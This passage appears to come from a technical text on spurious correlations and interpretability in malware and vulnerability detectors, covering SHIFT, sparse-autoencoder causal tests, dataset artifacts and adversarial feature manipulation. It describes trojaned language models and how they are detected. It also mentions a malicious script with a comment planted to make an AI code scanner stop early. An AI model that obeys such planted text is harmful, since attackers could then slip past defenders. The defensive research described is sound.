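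Measuring the effects exactly requires a separate run for every feature on every text, and the Pythia autoencoders contain hundreds of thousands of features. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects with integrated gradients, using the feature's actual activation as the input and zero as the baseline. They then averaged the estimates over many texts and kept the features with the largest effects.

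Zero is a normal value for a sparse feature, so setting one to zero is less drastic than blanking a section of a file. Setting dozens to zero at once can still produce a combination of values that the later layers never received in training.

### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues used this method to repair a classifier that had learned a spurious correlation, in a procedure they call Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). The classifier had to decide from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could get every training example right from gender alone.

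The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. SHIFT had four steps:

1. Train a simple linear classifier on the language model's internal numbers, using the biased data.
2. Find the internal features with the largest estimated effects on its accuracy. There were 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
3. Have a person inspect each feature and switch off those that seem irrelevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features.
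4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

One rejected feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. A feature that was kept responded to "nurse" and "RN".

The table gives percentages on the balanced test data. "Gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against the person's gender, so 50% means no dependence on gender overall. "Worst" is its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

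| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Rejected features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Rejected features off, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

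Because the four groups are the same size, the first two Pythia figures imply that the original classifier was about 99% accurate on male professors and female nurses, but only 24% to 25% accurate on female professors and male nurses. Switching off the rejected features changed these accuracies to about 92% and 84%. Switching off random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which features were switched off.

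For Gemma, switching off the features removed most of the dependence on gender but also damaged the classifier. By the same calculation, its accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from nearly 100% to about 77%. Retraining repaired the damage without restoring the bias, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data.

Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure with neurons, but could interpret almost none of them. They then used the balanced data to pick the neurons most involved in predicting gender. Removing these raised Pythia's accuracy only to 75.5% and lowered Gemma's to 65.1%, because the same neurons also helped identify the profession.

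### Was the test too easy?

Gender appears in biographies mostly through a few obvious words, so looking inside the network may not have been necessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested this on Pythia. Ten of the 55 rejected features came from the embedding, the first stage of the model, which represents each word separately. Switching off only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from switching off all 55. Switching off the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 58.5%, compared with 72.3% for the ten.

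The post also describes a much simpler repair, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased data and then train a classifier on an early layer. This gave 93.7% accuracy, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining, but only 86.5% when applied to the later layer that Marks and colleagues used.

The post concludes that the task was a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. This seems fair, because deleting gendered words requires someone to suspect gender already, whereas SHIFT can reveal an unexpected clue when a person inspects the features. The experiment could not show how well that works, because the researchers had built the gender bias into the data themselves. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which roughly matched SHIFT on this task with fewer features and less computing time, but the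 same objection applies to that result.

### Do active features have effects?

SHIFT selects features by their estimated effects. Many researchers instead look for features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then switch them off or strengthen them to change that behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether such correlations predict the effects of these interventions.

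An internal feature can accompany an output without affecting it, like the old compiler version in the invented detector. Guo, Li and Chen prove that if an intervention changes the network's internal values in a way that natural inputs never do, correlations on those inputs cannot, in general, determine even the direction of the intervention's effect.

Their experiments covered four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure effects. For each feature, they compared two predictions of the effect of switching it off. One came from a regression of the model's output on the feature's strength at the last word of the prompt, and the other from the model's gradients.

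Among features whose removal had some effect, the gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The regressions were right in only 17% to 35%. They did worse than guessing partly because Guo, Li and Chen counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and a regression that uses only the last word predicts zero for any feature active only earlier in the prompt.

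In every combination of model and task, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. But gradients describe only small changes, and their predictions became unreliable for most features when the researchers strengthened a feature to five times its highest observed activation.

Bal examined a different shortcut, which treats a feature as found if the autoencoder has a direction close to the true one. A common threshold is a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means that the directions are parallel. The true directions are unknown in a real language model, so Bal built a toy network that compressed 32 known features into 8 neurons. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the other 10.

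All 22 passed this test in a well-trained autoencoder, but two of the matches were inert. In an inert match, the autoencoder's feature never activates when the true feature is present, so switching it off does nothing. In a degraded autoencoder, 17 of 22 matches were inert. Bal also tried 83 concepts on GPT-2 small, a real language model. Only seven passed the similarity test, and one of those was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

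Some inert matches arose because the toy network stored two features as opposite directions. The similarity test does not account for sign, so one autoencoder feature can match both. But the autoencoder feature's activation cannot be negative, so it is active for only one of them. Switching it off had no effect on the other, even though pushing the network along the same direction did. A zero effect can therefore mean that the autoencoder represents a property badly, even if the network uses that property.

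The result can also depend on which autoencoder the experimenter uses. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word, because it is clear what these should do. They tested seven pairings of a language model with a set of autoencoders at every layer, 208 conditions in total. Switching off the features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of these conditions.

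The effects were often small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features, the average drop was 0.063 on the model's raw scale. This would reduce the word's odds by about 6% if all other words' scores stayed the same. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522.

Cho and colleagues also found large differences between families of autoencoders. With one family, LlamaScope, the word returned to within twice its original rank in the model's predictions 96% to 98% of the time. Features from the other two families were much harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the difference. An analyst who tested only one autoencoder could mistake a quirk of the autoencoder for a property of the model.

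### Looking for hidden triggers

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular word. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studied how to detect trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment that tested whether sparse autoencoders could find a feature for a trigger.

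The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with a trojaned one that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of both models. Many features were easy to interpret, including one for quantities and another for words about the past.

They then collected Wikipedia passages of three kinds. Some contained "playfully", some contained "talkative", which is about as common but triggered nothing, and some were a random sample. To keep the subject matter similar, they recorded only the features active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city. They measured the overlap between two kinds of passage as

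overlap = features active in both ÷ features active in either

If the autoencoders had learned a feature for the trojan, "playfully" should have reduced this overlap more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but comparisons between harmless passages showed the same pattern. The researchers therefore found no evidence of a trojan feature. They caution that an autoencoder might still learn such a feature, and suggest using knowledge of the trojan when training it. The experiment was a search for a candidate feature in only one pair of models, and it did not test causation by switching anything off.

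A simpler method worked much better when the researchers already knew the trigger. In 40 other language models, they labelled examples by whether the trojan was active. For each trojan, they found the direction between the two groups' average activations. They scored this direction by the probability that it ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, where 0.5 is chance. Using the best layer for each trojan, the average score was 0.935 and the median was 0.993.

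Detection was nearly perfect, at 0.998, for trojans whose planted response came immediately after the trigger in training. It averaged 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. However, creating the labels required the trigger, which a defender looking for an unknown trojan does not have.

All the experiments in this section used language models or toy networks, so they are not evidence that the method works on malware detectors. A developer could in principle train a sparse autoencoder on the layers of a network such as MalConv, but not on a detector made of decision trees, which has no layers. The features would probably also be harder to interpret than those of a language model. Most readers can see how "husband" and "née" are related, but it may take an experienced malware analyst to recognise what a set of byte sequences has in common.

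## Judging whether a causal feature belongs to the task

Suppose an experimenter adds a web address to an Android app and a detector's malware score falls. The experimenter now knows that the address lowers the score, but not whether it should. The lower score is reasonable if apps with that address are safer on the phones where the detector will run, but it is a mistake if they only look safer because of how the training data was collected. The detector's weights and outputs are the same in both cases, so the experimenter cannot distinguish them by measuring the model alone.

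The missing information has to come from outside the model. Researchers have three main ways to get it:

1. Ask experts what the feature is and how it could be connected with the label.
2. Change the composition of the data so that the suspect association weakens, and see what happens to the model.
3. Compare the model with a simple baseline that cannot use the information the task is supposed to require.

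### Stating the objective first

These checks work only once someone has said what the system is for. In their 2022 review of security research, Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation can be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another. They recommend that developers define the system's objective in advance, then check whether the correlations it has learned fit that objective.

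Whether the contestants' templates in the code authorship experiment belong to the task depends on what the classifier is for. A shared template would be excellent evidence for contest organisers who wanted to know whether two accounts belonged to the same person, but a classifier that relied on contest templates would be nearly useless to an investigator who wanted to know who wrote a piece of malware.

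It matters that the objective is written before the features are examined, because it is easy to excuse a feature after the fact. A developer who discovers that a malware detector relies on traces of the compiler can reply that it was meant to estimate risk from any available clue. A written objective prevents this and also determines which data the tests should use. "Classify Windows programs" is too vague. "Estimate the risk of a program that a customer has just downloaded" allows the publisher's identity as evidence, while "recognise malicious code" does not.

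### How often researchers have found the problem

Arp and colleagues looked for spurious correlations in 30 papers from four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed it with a third, giving the paper the benefit of the doubt. They found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers. The true figure is probably higher, because the reviewers often could not judge papers that did not try to explain their models' decisions.

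In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar review of 72 papers on large language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They judged that spurious correlations affected 22 of the papers (31%), only two of which discussed the problem. But they rated the problem as "likely present" in 17 of the 22, meaning that they thought it highly probable but had no explicit evidence, and as fully present in only four (5.6% of the 72).

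The two reviews don't show that the problem has become more common, because they used different categories and covered different kinds of research, and both depended on how much each paper revealed about its model.

### Asking experts

An expert first has to find out what the feature is. A six-byte sequence with a high importance score means little until someone finds it in real files, identifies the part of the file it comes from and reads the surrounding bytes. The expert can then ask whether anything links the sequence to the meaning of the label.

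Experts can also check whether the input contains enough information for the task. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) does this for vulnerability detection. It surveys 81 papers and finds that 88% defined the task as deciding from the source code of one function whether it contains a security flaw.

Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 drawn from each of three popular datasets (BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul), along with the patches that had changed them. Only 151 of the functions were the source of a vulnerability: 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

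For all 151, the reviewers needed information from outside the function to identify the flaw. One function divides by a number that other code supplies. It crashes if the number is zero, but the function alone doesn't show whether the other code rules that out. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 of them they could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

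A model that receives only the function therefore usually cannot settle the question. It may still have some evidence, since a function that doesn't check for zero is presumably riskier than one that does. Risse and colleagues conclude that the task is badly defined, which seems right, but their result doesn't mean that everything a model learns from a single function is spurious.

Experts also make mistakes. The two reviewers initially agreed on whether a function was vulnerable in 82% of cases and resolved the rest by discussion. An expert may dismiss a feature because nobody has yet discovered its connection with the label. It therefore helps to have more than one expert and to publish how often they agreed.

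### Changing the composition of the data

If a feature is useful only because of how researchers collected the data, it should become less useful when they collect the data differently. Arp and colleagues tested this with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese stores.

About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese stores. A researcher who ignores origin when collecting apps will therefore tend to get benign apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese stores.

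Arp and colleagues built two datasets, D1 and D2, each with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps. The malicious apps in D1 came from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina, while those in D2 came from Google Play. Each malicious app had been flagged by at least ten antivirus products.

They trained linear models on each dataset using two sets of features. One set was the strings from Drebin, the Android detector described earlier. The other came from OPSEQS, a detector that uses sequences of the basic instructions in an app's code. In the table, recall is the share of malware that the model caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

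| Measure | Drebin, D1 | Drebin, D2 | OPSEQS, D1 | OPSEQS, D2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Recall was 12.2% lower on D2 than on D1 for Drebin and 16.9% lower for OPSEQS. Accuracy was only 1.4% and 2.5% lower, because benign apps outnumber malicious ones by ten to one. A model that labeled every app benign would have an accuracy of about 91% on either dataset. Out of 1,000 malicious apps, Drebin missed 36 in D1 and 154 in D2, more than four times as many.

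The web address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app. Arp and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier had learned to recognise where apps came from rather than whether they were malicious. In a later, condensed version of the paper, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, they changed "indicating" to "suggesting" when stating this conclusion.

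The more cautious word is appropriate because the malware in D2 might be harder to detect. It got into Google's store, so it may be better disguised than the malware from the Chinese stores.

Another experiment in the 2022 paper makes this explanation less likely. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin separately on three stores, taking 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps from each. Recall was 0.846 for Google Play, 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina. So when benign and malicious apps came from the same store, Drebin caught a smaller share of the malware in the Chinese stores than in Google Play. Its recall on malware from the Chinese stores was 0.964 when the benign apps came from Google Play. Differences between stores probably account for much of the good result on D1.

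These classifiers must learn more than origin, though, since they still caught most of the malware within a single store. Arp and colleagues could have tested the D1 model on the malware in D2 to find out how much that model depended on origin.

Aghakhani and colleagues used the same approach with packers. They trained a classifier on benign programs packed with one group of packers and malicious programs packed with another. The classifier learned to label any program packed with the first group as benign and any program packed with the second as malicious, regardless of what the program did.

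They also left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifiers on programs packed with it. The classifiers wrongly flagged 43.65% of benign programs packed with tElock, 47.49% of those packed with PECompact and 83.06% of those packed with kkrunchy. This suggests that many of the useful features were traces of particular packers, since signs of what a program does should help whichever packer the author used.

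In a third experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues removed all the relevant information by packing every program with the encryption tool mentioned earlier, which hides what a program does until it runs. A classifier trained on these files could not separate benign from malicious programs, which is the correct result. If it had succeeded, that would have shown that some irrelevant difference between the two groups had survived the encryption.

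### Comparing with a simple baseline

A complex model may score well on a dataset without using the information that justified its complexity. Training a much simpler model on the same data takes little compute and can show whether this is possible.

Arp and colleagues tried this with VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. They used 39,757 code snippets involving buffers (fixed-size blocks of memory), 26% of which are labeled vulnerable. A program that writes past the end of a buffer can corrupt other data or let an attacker take control.

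Reading some of the snippets suggested that certain buffer sizes occurred in only one class. A count showed that 115 of 116 buffers of size 32 were in snippets labelled secure, as were 96 of 100 buffers of size 1,024. A 32-character buffer doesn't make code safer, so a model that used these sizes would be relying on a spurious correlation.

However, the buffer sizes cannot explain VulDeePecker's performance. The most lopsided sizes are rare, and the system replaces every number with a placeholder such as INT0 or INT1 before the network receives the code, so the network cannot tell a buffer of size 32 from one of size 100.

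Arp and colleagues' evidence about the network itself comes from an attribution method. The ten highest-scoring tokens (single units of code, such as names or symbols) included the placeholder INT1 in 70.8% of snippets and an opening bracket in 61.1%. They concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts. Attributions alone support this conclusion only weakly, for the reasons given earlier.

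The baseline, a linear model that used only runs of up to three neighbouring tokens, provides better evidence. It had about one-eighteenth as many parameters as VulDeePecker. With both models set to raise false alarms on 2.9% of secure snippets, the baseline caught 96.3% of the vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. A network that had learned how data moves through a program should have done much better than a model that ignores most of the code's order. VulDeePecker did worse, so it probably learned something similar to the baseline.

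The preprocessing also removes information that the task requires. Besides replacing the numbers, it cuts each snippet to 50 tokens. In some cases the remaining code doesn't show whether the data fit in the buffer, so a correct answer must come from a guess or some other clue.

Risse and colleagues used an even cruder baseline, a set of small decision trees trained on how often each word occurred in a function, regardless of word order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the baseline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the best published result. The "flag everything" column gives the F1 score of a program that calls every function vulnerable, which is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of functions labelled vulnerable.

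| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Flag everything | Word counts | Best published model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Risse and colleagues present the results on BigVul and Devign as evidence that models can exploit these datasets without detecting vulnerabilities. The BigVul result is impressive, but the F1 score on Devign is not, because flagging everything as vulnerable would score slightly higher. Accuracy is more informative on Devign, where the word-count classifier reached 63.2% and the best published model 67.6%, compared with about 52% for calling everything secure. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier barely beat flagging everything, so word counts cannot explain the best model's score.

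Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the leading models use such shortcuts. Word counts are also sometimes relevant. Some standard C functions are notorious for causing buffer overflows, so the name of one is a reasonable warning sign.

BigVul's wrong labels point more clearly to a spurious correlation. The experts reviewed 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 61 were not the source of any vulnerability. In about half of these, a patch had changed the function only to keep it compatible with a repair elsewhere. In others, the change was unrelated to security or the patch did not fix a vulnerability.

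To reach an F1 score of 0.96, a model must flag at least 92% of the functions labelled vulnerable. If the experts' sample is representative of the test data, the model must also flag at least 87% of the wrongly labelled ones. An ability to recognise vulnerabilities would not help with those functions, because they don't contain the vulnerabilities they were labelled for. The model must have used something else that the labelled functions have in common.

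A feature can be relevant to the task even when a simple baseline that uses it performs well. Arp and colleagues also examined Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for every packet of network traffic and feeds them to a group of neural networks. They tested it on a recording of an infection by Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic with 0.1% false alarms, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune.

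Traffic volume is relevant to the task because infected devices send a lot of traffic. The baseline showed that this recording was too easy to justify a complicated detector, but someone still had to decide whether traffic volume was legitimate evidence.

### Six mixes of packed and unpacked programs

*Beyond the Wrapper*, which Riyazuddin Mohammed and Lan Zhang published in May 2026, combines expert judgement with changes in the composition of the data. Mohammed and Zhang used 33,681 packed malicious, 12,647 packed benign and 4,396 unpacked benign programs that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected. From these they made six mixes of about 8,792 programs each. Half of each mix was packed malware, and only the benign half changed. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that calls every packed program malicious and every unpacked one benign.

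| Mix | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Accuracy of the packing rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | 100% |
| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | 90% |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | 70% |
| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | 60% |
| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | 50% |

For each mix, Mohammed and Zhang drew five datasets and trained a separate model on each. Every model was a TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and had to reach an accuracy above 90%. They then used Trustee to build a surrogate tree for each model and listed the features with nonzero importance in the tree.

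Next they looked up these features in real program files. For each feature, they read the surrounding bytes, noted which section of the file it was in and counted how many programs of each type contained it. Cybersecurity experts helped them decide whether each feature reflected the program's behaviour or was an unintended artifact.

In the first mix, the top feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV". It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign programs, but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The four letters are four processor instructions read as text. These instructions save data before a function starts work, and Mohammed and Zhang traced them to programs built with Microsoft's compiler. Packing scrambles the code, so the string disappears from most packed files. The string therefore indicates that a program is unpacked and was built with a particular compiler.

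Once the mix included packed benign programs, bytes from digital certificates became the dominant features. In the third mix, they were the top feature in all five runs. One such sequence occurred in 61% of the unpacked benign programs and 67% of the packed benign ones, but in only 4% of the malware. Certificate bytes remained dominant in the last three mixes, along with fragments of text such as part of a web address.

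The counts in the paper suggest why this happened. In the first mix, a rule that calls a program benign if it contains QQSV would be right about 80% of the time. A rule based on certificate bytes would be right about 79% of the time, if signed programs are as common there as in the third mix. In the fifth mix, most benign programs are packed. If packing hides QQSV in benign programs as often as in malware, the QQSV rule would be right only about 56% of the time. The certificate rule would be right about 81% of the time, because the certificate sits outside the packed code and survives. The models appear to have switched to the certificate bytes when QQSV became less reliable.

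#### The 85 to 90% figure

Mohammed and Zhang report that 85 to 90% or more of the features Trustee marked as important had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. They don't give the total number of features, and not all of their published lists fit the percentage. For the fifth mix, they list the top three features from each of the five runs, and seven of these 15 are sequences of processor instructions, which they count as behaviour. The percentage must therefore come from a longer list of features or vary considerably between mixes.

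The percentage also depends on a debatable distinction between compiler artifacts and other instruction sequences. The experts count QQSV as a compiler artifact, though it is a sequence of processor instructions like many of the others. Many of those others, such as a jump followed by a move and two pushes, could equally result from how the compiler generates code. The percentage would have been higher if the experts had treated all such sequences as artifacts, so it is best read as a rough summary of their judgements.

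#### A second model and a second dataset

To find out whether the result was specific to TabNet, Mohammed and Zhang repeated the experiment with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They report the same pattern, with QQSV ranked highest in the first mix and certificate bytes dominant later.

For the first mix, though, the top five features and their importance scores match TabNet's to three decimal places. Two such different models are unlikely to produce the same five scores, so this is probably a copying error, and the first mix does not count as an independent check. The scores for the other mixes differ between the models and support the finding about certificates.

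They also trained XGBoost on EMBER, an older dataset of Windows programs, and published results for three runs. In the first run, a measure of randomness in the file's bytes had an importance of 1.0, so the surrogate tree used no other feature. In the second, the only feature was whether the program imports GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen. In the third, a feature related to web addresses had an importance of 0.775, and the frequency of one byte value accounted for the remaining importance.

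Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the classifier relies on one feature at a time. More likely, the trees imitated the classifier badly, since it was more than 95% accurate and probably didn't achieve that by checking for one drawing function. The trees' fidelity would help to show which explanation is right, but Mohammed and Zhang don't report it for any of their experiments.

#### What the design leaves open

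None of the six mixes contains unpacked malware. In the first five, the only unpacked programs are benign, so a model can always treat an unpacked program as safe. In the sixth, every program is packed, so packing can't influence the results. To separate the effect of packing from the effect of being malicious, researchers would need a mix with both packed and unpacked programs in each class.

The gap also affects the main conclusion, that the models relied more on artifacts than on behaviour. Packing hides a program's code, and all of the malware was packed, so the models had little chance to learn what malicious code looks like. They may have used certificates only because they lacked better evidence, and might have relied more on behaviour if the training data had included enough unpacked malware.

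Unpacked malware is hard to find. Aghakhani and colleagues started with 5,752 malicious programs that their tools classified as unpacked. They checked 20 by hand, found that 18 were packed, and discarded the whole group. If those 20 were typical, only about 575 of the programs were unpacked, although 20 programs are too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers could look for more unpacked malware, or unpack some of the packed malware and check that it still runs.

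The five runs are also not fully independent. The collection has only 4,396 unpacked benign programs, and the first mix uses all of them, so the benign half of the data was the same in every run. The agreement between runs shows that the result does not depend on which malware was sampled, but QQSV might still be a quirk of those benign programs.

Finally, the importance scores come from surrogate trees, and nobody tested whether changing the features changes the models' outputs. As the VPN example showed, even a tree with perfect fidelity can identify the wrong bytes. A direct test would remove the signatures from signed programs, most of which would still run, and compare the models' outputs before and after. The association in the data is well established, because the counts of certificate bytes do not depend on the trees, but it is less certain how much TabNet and XGBoost rely on it.

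### App origins and digital signatures

Mohammed and Zhang treat certificate bytes as an artifact, and Arp and colleagues treat an app's origin the same way. Both features could be legitimate evidence for a different kind of detector.

Whether an app's origin belongs to the task depends on what the model is used for and what is claimed about it. If a company makes a scanner for phones whose owners install apps from many stores, and some of those stores really do distribute more malware than others, the store is relevant evidence of risk. If Google wants to check apps submitted to its own store, every app has the same origin, so D2 is the appropriate test. If a researcher claims that a model recognises malicious code, origin is a spurious clue even if it predicts the label perfectly.

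The string play.google.com is a poor measure of an app's origin, because it is only a web address in the code and an app from any store can contain it, for instance as a link to another app. A scanner meant to use origin should get it from a record of how the app reached the phone. Origin also looks more informative in D1 than it is, because all of D1's malware comes from Chinese stores. D2 contains 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, so coming from Google Play does not make an app safe.

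A digital signature is more plausibly relevant. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the program and that nobody has altered the signed contents since. A signature from a well-known publisher with a reputation to protect is a good reason to lower the estimated risk. But the signature is evidence of who published the program and does not directly show what the code does, so a detector meant to recognise malicious code should ignore it.

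The features in *Beyond the Wrapper* record whether a file contains certain six-byte sequences, not whether its signature is valid. One of the sequences that XGBoost's surrogate trees ranked highest encodes the country "US" in the standard format for certificates. Those bytes would be the same in a certificate that had expired, one copied from another program, or one made by the malware's author. Windows can check whether a signature is valid by comparing it with the file's contents and tracing the certificate to an authority it trusts. A developer who considers signatures relevant should use the result of that check as the feature instead of the raw bytes.

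A detector can give legitimate evidence the wrong weight. Packing may be a modest sign of risk, but how modest depends on which programs the detector will receive. In the security vendor's data described earlier, packing was at least 1.5 times as common in malicious files as in benign ones. Aghakhani and colleagues also cite a study of 3 million software downloads from the web, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones used known packers, a ratio of about 1.07. A detector trained on the first of the six mixes, where all the malware and none of the benign software is packed, would treat packing as conclusive in both settings.

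## Judging whether an adversary could change the feature

A detector can rely on a feature that belongs to the task and still be easy to fool, if malware authors can change that feature without giving anything up. To judge this, a defender can ask five questions about each causal feature:

1. Who controls it?
2. What does changing it cost?
3. Does the program still work after the change?
4. What else changes at the same time?
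5. Can the adversary also influence the data the detector learns from?

Whoever writes a program controls almost everything in the file, including text the computer ignores. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a malicious script used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment meant to make an AI code scanner stop before it reached the harmful part. Other features, such as a valid signature from a known publisher or a phone's record of which store supplied an app, depend on someone else.

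### Changing a feature vector and changing a program

In many robustness experiments, researchers edit only the feature vector, the list of numbers that the detector receives, even though there may be no real program that matches the edited list. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of adding an object to a PDF. This makes the file larger, so an adversary may be unable to add an object and shrink the file at the same time.

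Researchers also tend to penalise large edits. That makes sense for photographs, where a person might notice the difference, but victims don't inspect a program's bytes. Malware still works after an attacker adds thousands of instructions that do nothing, but removing a single script tag can break it.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out four conditions for a realistic change to a program. *REPLICANT* (2026), on attacking and hardening malware detectors, still uses them:

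- The adversary has some practical way to make the change.
- The program keeps its malicious behaviour.
- The program looks genuine to an analyst who inspects it.
- The change survives the defender's preprocessing, such as a step that strips out unused content.

The condition about preprocessing helps defenders because the properties that preprocessing alters are often connected with fragile or spurious features. If a routine clean-up step changes a detector's classification of a program without changing what the program does, the detector was probably relying on such a feature.

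*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) shows how few features an adversary can set precisely. The researchers built a tool to set chosen features to chosen values in arbitrary Windows programs without breaking them. The EMBER dataset they used has 2,351 features, most of which are hashed, meaning that a formula assigns many different strings or names to a small number of shared counters. Working out which string would produce a particular set of counts is very hard, so they excluded the hashed features, which left 35. They then removed features that depend on several others, such as the total number of sections, which left 17.

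Later researchers have reused this number. For example, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) treats 17 features as modifiable in BODMAS, another Windows dataset. But the 17 are only the features that a general-purpose tool could set to a chosen value, so the other 2,334 features in EMBER are not necessarily safe. An adversary may only need to push a feature in a helpful direction, and Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that padding a program with useless content can alter almost any static feature.

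### Checking that the program still works

An evasion succeeds only if the changed program still does harm, but many experiments have counted changed programs as successes even when they no longer did any. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier methods of altering Android malware. Most of the evaluations checked little more than whether the altered app could be installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally after its malicious part has stopped working. None of the ten evaluations compared the app's API calls before and after the change.

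Several of the methods also caused side effects because they copied whole pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. In one example, an attempt to add a single web address also brought in an unrelated class for telephone functions. Such additions change other features and sometimes stop the app from working. Scano and colleagues conclude that earlier studies considerably overstated how often the attacks succeed.

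The threat from altered apps is real, though poor experiments had exaggerated it. Scano and colleagues made narrower changes to apps and compared the apps' logs and API calls before and after. The altered apps still evaded four research detectors at high rates, and the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal fell by roughly half.

### Adding is usually easier than removing

Gimenez and colleagues stress that some changes to a program are much harder to make than others. Widely available tools can add a section to a Windows program automatically. Removing an imported function generally requires the source code, which criminals who rent or buy their malware may not have. A feature that one adversary can easily change can therefore be fixed for another.

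They express this with a relation between programs. If M is the set of changes available to an adversary, then

P ≤_M P′

means that the adversary can turn program P into program P′. The relation need not hold in reverse. Someone who can turn a program with five sections into one with six may have no way to go back. A defender who calls a feature hard to change should therefore say for whom, and in which direction.

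Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features that are difficult to change without the source code, or difficult to reduce, such as the number of imported functions. They advise against histograms, which record the proportion of each byte value. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 characters in a program's readable strings (20%) are the letter "e". An adversary who cannot remove any of them can still lower the proportion to 10% by adding 1,000 other characters. The count stays at 200, so a detector that used the count would be unaffected. Monotonic classifiers, whose malware score never falls when a feature's value rises, also rely on content being easier to add than to remove.

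*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* turns the asymmetry into a rule that attackers can increase a feature but never decrease it. The rule is convenient, but some adversaries can do more than it allows. A malware author with the source code can rewrite the program, and Scano and colleagues' changes included disguising an app's existing components as well as adding new ones.

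### Relevance and manipulability are separate

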